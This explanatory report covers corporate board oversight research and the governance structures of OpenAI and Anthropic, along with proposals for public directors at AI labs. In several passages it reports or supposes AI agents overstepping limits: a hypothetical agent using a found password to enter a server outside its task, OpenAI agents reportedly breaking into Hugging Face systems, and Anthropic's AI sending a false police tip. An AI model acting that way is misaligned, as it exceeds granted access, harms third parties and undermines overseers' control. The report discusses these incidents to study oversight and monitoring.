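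Much of their analysis compares a company with an average share of co-opted directors, about five on a board of ten, to one where the share is 79%, or about eight. With eight, the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal was almost two thirds weaker. The chief executive also earned about 7% ($345,000) more a year, without taking on more risk from the share price. Investment in buildings and equipment was about 3% higher, though this result disappeared when the economists compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

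The overall share of independent directors explained very little. Independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive arrived were associated with lower CEO pay and a closer link between performance and dismissal, while those who joined later were associated with higher pay and a weaker link.

Coles and his co-authors got similar results after adjusting for two other possible explanations. A chief executive who has lasted ten years will have seen most of the board replaced, and may have lasted because they were good at the job. New directors might also be lenient simply because they are inexperienced. The study's measure of dismissal is crude, since it counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

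A change in stock exchange rules provided a better test. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq moved to require a majority of independent directors on every listed company's board. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who had necessarily arrived after the chief executive. The rule was meant to strengthen oversight, but it also increased co-option, for reasons largely unrelated to each company's performance. In this test the effect on pay held up clearly, the effect on dismissals barely held up, and the effect on investment was no longer statistically significant. The new estimate for pay was nearly four times the original, so the test is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

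The measure is awkward to apply to public appointments. It would count a director as co-opted if a minister appointed them after the chief executive took office, even though the chief executive had no part in the choice. Public appointment should avoid the problem if directors are lenient because they owe the chief executive their seats, but it would help much less if they are lenient because newcomers tend to accept whoever is already in charge. Coles and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because nearly all the chief executives in their data had some influence over appointments. Managers at the Reserve Banks also had influence, because they found most of the candidates for the public's seats.

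### Friends of the chief executive

Richard Grasso filled his pay committee with friends, according to the inquiry into his pay. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether such ties matter more generally. They studied America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005, and treated a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of the following:

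- military service
- a university, if they were born no more than three years apart
- a region of birth within the United States, or a foreign country of birth
- an academic subject
- an industry
- a connection to the same fellow director.

By the usual test of independence, which covers only business and family ties, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive. At Cardinal Health, a medical supplier, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were independent by the usual test, but only five had no social tie to the chief executive. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

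The chief executives in the study earned $12.8 million a year on average. Those whose boards passed the stricter test earned about $3.3 million less than others in similar circumstances, whereas passing the usual test made no detectable difference to pay. The extra pay that went with social ties was followed by slightly worse company results. That is hard to explain if these were complicated companies that benefited from having both a highly paid chief executive and a board that gets on with them.

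Hwang and Kim define a social tie broadly. Two Southerners who both studied economics would qualify even if they had never met before the director joined the board. Counting such pairs as tied would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, so it is not a strong reason to dismiss the result, but it does make it harder to say that friendship itself is the cause.

The share of socially tied directors also changed with the chief executive, falling from 27% to 25% when a new one arrived and then rising to 28% by the third year. This looks like chief executives choosing people similar to themselves, although the rise amounts to about a third of one director on a board of ten.

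Larger studies of networks disagree about how to interpret chief executives' connections. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies, which concluded that chief executives are paid more when they are linked to their directors, even through friends of friends. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009) found that each extra connection to an executive or director outside the company added about $17,000 to a chief executive's pay. This premium was no larger at companies with weaker governance, so they concluded that boards were paying for useful contacts. That explanation fits chief executives' outside contacts better than their ties to the directors who set their pay.

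### What dissent costs a director

Fees and the hope of another term could also keep directors quiet. Brick, Palmon and Wald (2006), in *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, found that companies which paid their directors unusually well also tended to overpay their chief executives, and that these companies later underperformed. They suspected that directors and chief executives were doing each other favours. A generous company would pay both well without any such bargain, though that does not explain the later underperformance.

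Votes are more direct evidence. Most companies keep them secret, but listed companies in China must disclose when an independent director dissents. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that Chinese directors were more likely to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them was gone, and in the last 60 days before they or the chairman left. This fits the idea that directors feel indebted to whoever chose them and speak more freely when they have less to lose. Directors who dissented were also more likely to stop getting board seats altogether.

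Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, reached a more encouraging conclusion from similar data. Directors who had a career to protect dissented more often, and eventually gained more outside opportunities and faced less risk of punishment by regulators. Both studies may be right about different people. An objection might help a young accountant build a reputation but end a retired official's time on boards. Any reward depends on other people learning about the dissent, which in most countries they would not.

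A government-appointed director doesn't need the chief executive's favour to keep the seat, but may want a better-paid one elsewhere afterwards. Directors of Israel's state-owned companies receive only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, note that people still want these seats, partly for the contacts and for experience that private companies pay well for. Directors who hope to move on to such companies have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

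### Why a chief executive may tell a tougher board less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a board friendly to management can also have advantages. In their model, directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and both jobs depend on information that the chief executive controls. If the chief executive shares it, the directors give better advice but can also interfere more effectively.

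Suppose a chief executive wants to build a factory and knows about a flaw in the plan that the directors cannot see.

1. If the chief executive tells the board, its advice is worth 10 to them.
2. But the board may then cancel the factory, which would cost the chief executive 30.
3. A friendly board would cancel 20% of the time, at an expected cost of 6. The chief executive gains 4 by telling it about the flaw.
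4. A tough board would cancel 60% of the time, at an expected cost of 18. The chief executive would lose 8 by telling it, so says nothing.
5. A board that does not know about the flaw approves the plan.

The tough board therefore never cancels the factory, while the friendly board cancels it one time in five. With these numbers, the most effective board would cancel just under a third of the time, because the chief executive would not confide in a tougher one.

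This result depends on the directors' advice being valuable. If they know little about the business and their advice is worth only 3, the chief executive will confide only in a board that would cancel less than 10% of the time. A public-interest director with no knowledge of the industry could therefore be unwelcome both because they are likely to be critical and because they have little useful advice to offer.

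It also depends on the chief executive controlling the information. If inspectors would have found the flaw anyway, the tough board can cancel the factory 60% of the time, and the chief executive gains nothing by staying silent. A later model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), similarly predicts friendly boards where the chief executive knows much more than the directors, and less friendly ones where directors can easily find things out. A government that wants a demanding director should therefore also pay for that director's staff, or require managers to report certain facts to the whole board.

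Chief executives may also respond to a tougher board by relying more on allies among their managers. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that after a rule made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen where chief executives formed more ties with the independent directors. Since top executives brief the board, a more independent board could end up hearing from less independent managers. But Kim and Lu found that these closer connections were associated with better performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, so they were not always harmful.

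Some evidence suggests that loyal boards help companies take sensible risks. According to *The bright side of co-opted boards*, companies with more co-opted directors, and especially more co-opted independent directors, were more innovative. Their chief executives' pay and jobs depended less on recent performance, which may have made the executives more willing to fund research that could fail. This is a different interpretation of the pattern that Coles, Daniel and Naveen found. The dismissal figures alone cannot show whether a board that keeps a chief executive after a bad year is patient or weak.

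More recent work is less favourable. Miah (2025) links co-opted boards to stronger takeover defences, which protect managers from outside pressure, and to higher pay and poorer financial performance. The harm was smaller at companies with better governance and more women on the board and in management. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, reports both favourable and unfavourable findings. The case for patience with failed projects is weaker for a public-interest director than for shareholders. Shareholders may accept a few failures in exchange for one big success, but people living near a chemical plant do not share in the profits from a risky new process.

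### What the minutes of Israeli boards recorded

Nearly all this evidence concerns ordinary independent directors. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied directors more like those that governments appoint, and used uncensored minutes to see what those directors did in meetings. The minutes came from eleven Israeli companies, nine of which the state owned outright. They covered a year at each company, between 2007 and 2009, and ran to 4,758 pages on 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 items.

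Ministers had appointed the directors, usually with the finance minister and one other acting jointly. Directors needed some connection to a minister, but the law restricted political appointments and almost no directors were politicians. Their reappointment did not depend on their own performance or the company's. The chief executive could not sit on the board but attended almost every meeting.

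These boards voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions, and about 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. In 99% of cases, managers gave them a single option to consider. Removing the chief executive's power over appointments evidently did not produce boards that often voted against the chief executive.

The same minutes also record directors asking for more information on 8% of items and taking some initiative of their own on 8.1%, for example by changing the terms of a lease before approving it. The average meeting covered about six items, and in 63% of meetings the directors did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive. In at least two cases they forced a chief executive out without any public sign of it. Studies that rely on public announcements to identify dismissals would miss such departures, and the age rule that Coles and his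 co-authors used would catch them only if the chief executive was under 60.

It is hard to say how often a good board should oppose its chief executive. Directors may rarely object because management has co-opted them, or because a competent chief executive mostly proposes things they can accept. Israeli law also required these companies to follow business considerations, as a company with no state shareholder would, so the government-appointed directors' job was not to put the public's interests ahead of profit. Directors appointed to do that would probably find more to object to.

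Some of the agreement may also have been reluctant. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*, surveyed outside directors and found that they tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about a struggling company's strategy. Directors who thought they were alone were less likely to speak up, so the company kept the same strategy. One public-interest director could change this without any extra votes by raising a doubt early and showing the others that they are not alone, though doing so would take some courage for a new director.

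Board minutes omit anything that happened outside the meeting. A vote can be unanimous because the chief executive telephoned three directors beforehand and talked them out of their objections, or because the directors talked the chief executive out of the worst part of the plan. To tell which happened, a researcher would need the draft that managers circulated before those calls and the version that the board approved.

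## Outside control of the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, are both public benefit corporations. A separate body chooses most or all of the directors at each company, a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. No government appoints directors to either board. Most of the evidence about who controls the companies comes from legal documents, because no researcher has published minutes from either board.

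### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees. They own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, as the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. FINRA's board fills its public seats in a similar way, with the same risk that members will choose people like themselves.

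Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four trustees as of October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July, and Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

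Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules, because a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but a waiting period, like the one the OECD recommends for politicians joining state-owned companies, would reduce the temptation to be lenient.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis, and Stubbs knows how to judge scientific evidence, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts when deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

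### How many directors the trust controls

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust owns one Class T share, which lets it elect directors. It cannot sell the share and earns nothing from it. The seven founders control one Class F share through Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% for holders of the ordinary Class A shares.

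| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Common shareholders | Founders and Class A shareholders |
| One | Preferred shareholders | Founders and Class A shareholders |
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents |

In most accounts, the trust has four of the seven seats. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, the trust nominates the seventh director but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee, so the trust can count on only three votes, one short of a majority.

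Suppose the managers want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and the question reaches the board. The trustees can replace any of their three directors who supports the release. If the three directors elected by the founders and other shareholders vote in favour, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that director without the founders' agreement.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report on the prospectus, carried by KSL, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

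The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. A founder can stay in the group with only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, which would greatly reduce their financial stake but not their votes.

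The special share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but the founders could stay for decades.

Even before the listing, the trust did not use all its power. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the trust had in effect given up its majority for more than four months. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

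### What Anthropic's directors can stop

All seven directors must weigh shareholders' returns against Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Boston 25 News, illustrates the difference this makes with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

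The duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but leaves the balance to their judgement. It also doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on that question.

At the time of the October filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Both appear to have held trust seats before the listing. The published descriptions of the committee do not mention any power to halt a release.

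The trustees have even less direct control. NDTV Profit notes that the prospectus gives them no power to dismiss the chief executive. Gadinis says that they cannot make everyday decisions and can only try to remove directors they disagree with. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. This may refer to the trust's influence over the board, or to rights in agreements that Anthropic had not published.

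Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of the shares. loops presumes that this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

### Who can change the trust

In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

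After reading the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders are due to get Class E shares, which carry votes on a limited set of matters and have no financial value. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree.

Both descriptions can be right. An outside investor who bought every Class A share could not remove the trust, but the founders might be able to if the staff supported them. The trust is therefore much better protected against outside investors than against Anthropic's own people, and OpenAI's board lost mainly to the company's own people.

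### Sam Altman's removal and return

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and investors also pressed for his return. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

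The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. If a software company's staff leave, its board has little left to control. A threat to leave would have been less effective at most of the companies in earlier cases, because another employer could not have hired the whole workforce of a railway or a power company within a week.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust caused the dispute, according to Stokel-Walker. People often describe the dispute as one about AI safety, and Fortune reports that safety was part of the reason. The directors in 2023 gave the staff only a vague accusation against a popular chief executive. The case therefore does not show what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous release and explained why. Some employees might support them, particularly at a company that recruits people who worry about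 AI risk.

An outside board can also be too independent. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board after the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments in response. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Someone who thinks an AI lab's outside directors are wrong about safety might make the same criticism of them.

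### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, enforce charity law and could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

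Under the memorandum with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. This right is stronger than the Anthropic trust's because no shareholder or committee chooses any of OpenAI's directors. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement on the conversion, on questions of safety and security the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

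The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Few outside directors in other industries have had such a specific power. Proxy holders at defence contractors come close, but a federal agency backs them and can end the company's access to classified work.

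Normally, a Safety Advisory Group inside the company assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To change that decision, the committee has to learn about a problem early enough to step in and be willing to delay a product that competitors may be about to match.

Most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board, so when they supervise the company, they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly making grants.

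Two people sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined in September 2026, shortly before a deadline set by the conditions, which gave the foundation a year to have at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which suggests that few people are qualified for these roles.

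Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what managers tell the directors, and then vote at the foundation on whether those directors should keep their seats. An ordinary observer, like the one Microsoft once had at OpenAI, has no such vote. But Christiano has only one vote on the foundation's board, and most of its other members also sit on the company board he observes.

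The two attorneys general do not choose any of these people. Their influence comes from the conditions, which they could ask a court to enforce. Someone would first have to notice a breach, and Aprill points out that OpenAI does not have to publish much about how it is governed.

### What these bodies did in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. It had earlier limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

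No public record appears to show that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the company's pauses, or that Anthropic's trust or safety and risk committee intervened. News reports attribute these decisions to the companies. The trust's visible actions that year were appointments, such as those of Bernanke and Stubbs.

This does not show that the committees did nothing. Managers may have held back a model because they expected Kolter's committee to stop it, and the committee may prefer to settle such matters privately. But an outsider could not tell such a committee from one that accepted whatever managers proposed. If the committee published a short notice whenever it reviewed a delayed release, stating whether it had asked for the delay, outsiders would at least know that it was involved.

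### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees, though OpenAI's belongs to the foundation, so an outside auditor could make more difference to them. The auditor could tell the directors things that managers had missed or left out, provided it reported to the committee and not only to the managers.

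The accord is voluntary, so a company that abolished its committee would break a public promise but not the law. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the system as depending on public trust in the companies to police themselves. It also reports that after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House said that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies. The administration has not asked for board seats.

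Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund. The plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress's approval. The stake would not necessarily come with a board seat, since the government took a larger stake in Intel and got none. Proposals for government-appointed directors at AI labs are separate from these arrangements.

### Whether to call them public-interest directors

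Private parties can appoint public-interest directors. Commercial banks, for example, elect some of the directors who represent the public at the Federal Reserve Banks. Anthropic created the trust's seats so that people with no financial stake could hold the company to a purpose that concerns everyone. A charity with a similar purpose chooses OpenAI's whole board.

But the founders wrote the purpose, and the public has no part in interpreting it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. A trustee or foundation director who shared that belief could do the job conscientiously without ever considering an objection that would seem obvious to someone outside the industry, and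 nobody outside could vote that person out.

The directors' legal duties are another reason not to call them public-interest directors. Those elected by Anthropic's trust have the same duty as those elected by the founders, and must weigh profit along with other considerations. The President's appointees at Fannie Mae were in a similar position. "Constituency director" is a better term for the directors Anthropic's trust elects, with the trust as the constituency. At OpenAI, the company's directors come closer to the public-interest definition on safety matters, because the conditions require them to ignore shareholders' returns.

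The trustees, Kolter and Christiano fit the label better than most of the company directors do, because their positions exist to keep a company to a public purpose. None of them has a vote on the board of the company they oversee.

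## Whether public directors could oversee safety decisions at AI labs

In 2026 two American politicians proposed giving the public votes on the boards of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half of each large AI company's shares under public ownership, along with the board seats those shares could win. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted public directors to have a majority. Their proposals resemble a plan from the 1970s that had a more developed account of what such directors would do from day to day.

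### Christopher Stone's plan

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone argued that fines and lawsuits often fail to stop companies from doing harm, partly because a company usually learns about a new hazard long before lawmakers do. He wanted people inside the company to look for such hazards and make sure its leaders knew about them.

Under Stone's plan, a federal commission would nominate general public directors for the largest companies. They would have their own staff, inspect the company's records, and hear employees' concerns. Stone also proposed special public directors for companies with a particular problem, such as repeated lawbreaking or a hazard that the law did not yet adequately address. Frontier AI labs fit the description of companies with such a hazard well.

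Critics of public directors objected that managers would settle sensitive matters before board meetings, and that nobody could say what the public interest required in most business decisions. They also expected the directors to adopt management's view. Stone's inquiry powers partly address managers' secrecy by letting directors get information for themselves. But directors who spend more time at a company may also be easier for management to win over.

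The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and two colleagues published a rival plan in 1976. Shareholders would elect the whole board, but each director would take charge of one subject, such as consumer protection. Congress adopted neither plan.

### Sanders's half share

Sanders introduced his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Each covered company would pay a tax in new shares, giving a public fund half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The tax would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond the frontier labs.

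A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the fund's shares. The President would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, choosing each from a separate list. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three, and they would have to consult the other party's senior committee members on only five of the seven. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, nevertheless describes the names as bipartisan. At most four commissioners could belong to the same party.

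The bill tells the commission to fill "the largest number" of board seats that the fund's shares entitle it to, and does not require equal representation. Press reports often gave the wrong number of seats. Sanders had promised "equal representation on each company's board" in an article published before the bill, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, repeated the promise.

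With half the shares, the fund could win all of the board seats or none of them. Unless a Delaware company's charter provides otherwise, the candidates with the most votes win. If every other shareholder voted against the fund's candidates, the result would be a tie and the sitting directors would stay. If only 90% of the other shares voted, the fund could win every seat by 50 votes to 45.

The bill would also give the fund half of any special class of shares. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to issue a second Class T share, giving the trust and the fund equal votes on the directors whom the trust now elects alone. At OpenAI, the result would depend on the legal form of the foundation's right to appoint directors. If the right comes with a class of shares, the fund would get half of that class. If the charter gives the right to the foundation by name, the fund might not be able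 to elect any directors, even with half of OpenAI's stock.

The fund's directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Pursuing these goals would count as consistent with their duties even if it conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders. Nobody could sue them for advancing those goals, or challenge a board decision because it did so. American Action Forum thinks this would also protect other directors who voted with them. The bill protects the board's decision but does not mention those directors, so a court might have to decide whether they were personally liable.

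The bill doesn't give the fund's directors any staff or say what they may tell the commission. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving the commission, but neither ban applies to the directors, who would know far more of the companies' secrets. The commission would have to publish an annual report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards. The drafters probably changed one clause and forgot to update the other.

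In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. But the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and President Trump could veto a new version.

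### A public majority, or no seats at all

El-Sayed supports Sanders's half share but wants more public control. His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate), would have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at every frontier lab. The labs would have to become public benefit corporations, and the public directors could never go back to work for a big technology company. A separate agency would test models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

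El-Sayed does not specify who would appoint or elect the public directors, or how they could be removed. His precedents are also weaker than he suggests. He mentions Norway's seats on Equinor's board, but the Norwegian state does not appoint Equinor's directors. He also cites the Federal Reserve's public-interest directors as independent of the banks, although commercial banks elect half of them.

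Altman's plan to give the government 5% of OpenAI offers the public much less. When he floated public ownership earlier, he did not offer board positions, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). He suggested that other leading labs give up the same share, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), but it was unclear whether they would agree. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation.

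Sanders told AP that people like Altman and Trump might be hoping to "buy off the public" with a small share. A 5% stake without a board seat would give the government a financial return if a lab did well, but no new information about whether its models were safe.

### One release decision

Suppose a lab has finished testing a new AI agent. In 4 of 200 test runs, the agent violated its instructions by using a password it found to enter a server outside the scope of its task. Engineers add a monitor and replay the four runs, and the monitor catches three. A competitor is about to release a similar agent, so managers want to release theirs in ten days.

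The table compares four positions on the lab's board for a case where the release needs the board's consent and the board papers include the test results.

| Position | What the person learns | When | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The board papers and discussion, unless the board excludes them | When the papers arrive | Nothing |
| One director in seven | The same, plus the full test records on request | When the papers arrive, or earlier if they ask | A release on which the other six split three to three |
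| Four directors in eight | The same, with enough votes to block a safety committee that excludes them | Possibly when the tests finish | Any release, if all four vote against it |
| One director who must report to a regulator | The same as any other director | The same, with the regulator hearing soon afterwards | Whatever the regulator has the power to stop |

A board observer could ask about a run that the monitor missed. Managers might then decide to test for another week, but they could also ignore the question.

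A single public director could demand the records and discover that the engineers had rerun only the four tests known to have failed, not the other 196. That would be a good argument for delaying the release. But if it persuaded none of the other six directors, and each was independently 90% likely to approve the release, the public director's vote would decide the result only about 1.5% of the time.

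If the release needed the board's approval, four directors out of eight could block it with a tied vote. If managers could release a model unless the board forbade it, the public directors would need a fifth vote to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not clearly reserve this decision for the board, and Sanders's bill would not change that, so even a board with many public directors might hear about the four runs only after the release. If El-Sayed's majority found out in time, it could at least order managers to wait.

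A director with a duty to report would not need to persuade colleagues. However, American labs generally do not need a federal licence to release a model, so the regulator would have to rely on other powers, some of which can be strong. Avcioglu reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with a government export-control directive, and restored it after addressing officials' safety concerns.

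The duty would also need a clear trigger. If the director had to report only unsafe releases, managers would argue that the monitor had made this one safe. Requiring a report on every test in which a model exceeded its authorised scope would alert the regulator to the four runs, but also to many trivial cases.

By the time a board reviews a model's release, the model may already have done harm. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such incidents arise well before a model is final. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the timing is not in doubt. To prevent a similar incident, public directors would need some say over how a lab tests its models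 and uses them internally.

### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Most people a government might appoint could not judge whether the monitor was good enough, and specialists are unsure too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to learn much from such tests about how a model will behave elsewhere.

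A director without technical training, such as a retired judge, could still usefully ask whether anyone outside the team had repeated the tests, what result would have made managers hold the agent back, and whether they chose that threshold before they saw the results. Checking the answers would require staff like those in Stone's plan, and a government would have to compete with the labs' salaries to hire them.

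Requiring board approval could slow releases, because boards meet only a few times a year, and a lab can lose customers to a competitor after a short delay. The board could limit delays by deciding in advance which test results require its consent before release, such as any unauthorised entry into another system, and letting managers release everything else. The labs already delay some models themselves, as OpenAI did when it shelved its planned October release.

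Labs also have good reasons for secrecy, since details of how they train models could help a competitor or a hostile government. Directors at foreign-owned defence contractors already handle military secrets, so a government can find people who will keep them. Deciding what public directors should pass on is harder. Under Sanders's bill, Delaware's cases on sharing information with an appointer would probably apply, and those cases favour a shareholder whose votes chose the director. A lab could reply that the commission's goals conflict with its own. Congress could prevent this dispute by listing what the directors must report and to which official.

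### Loyalty, competitors and the White House

Sanders's bill gives the fund's directors five goals but doesn't rank them. Holding back the agent would help public safety, but if the lab were short of money, it could also lead to redundancies and threaten the lab's solvency. Ireland's public interest directors were likewise not told how to weigh taxpayers' interests against those of people in mortgage arrears. A duty that covered only safety, like the one OpenAI's directors have on safety questions, would be easier to follow.

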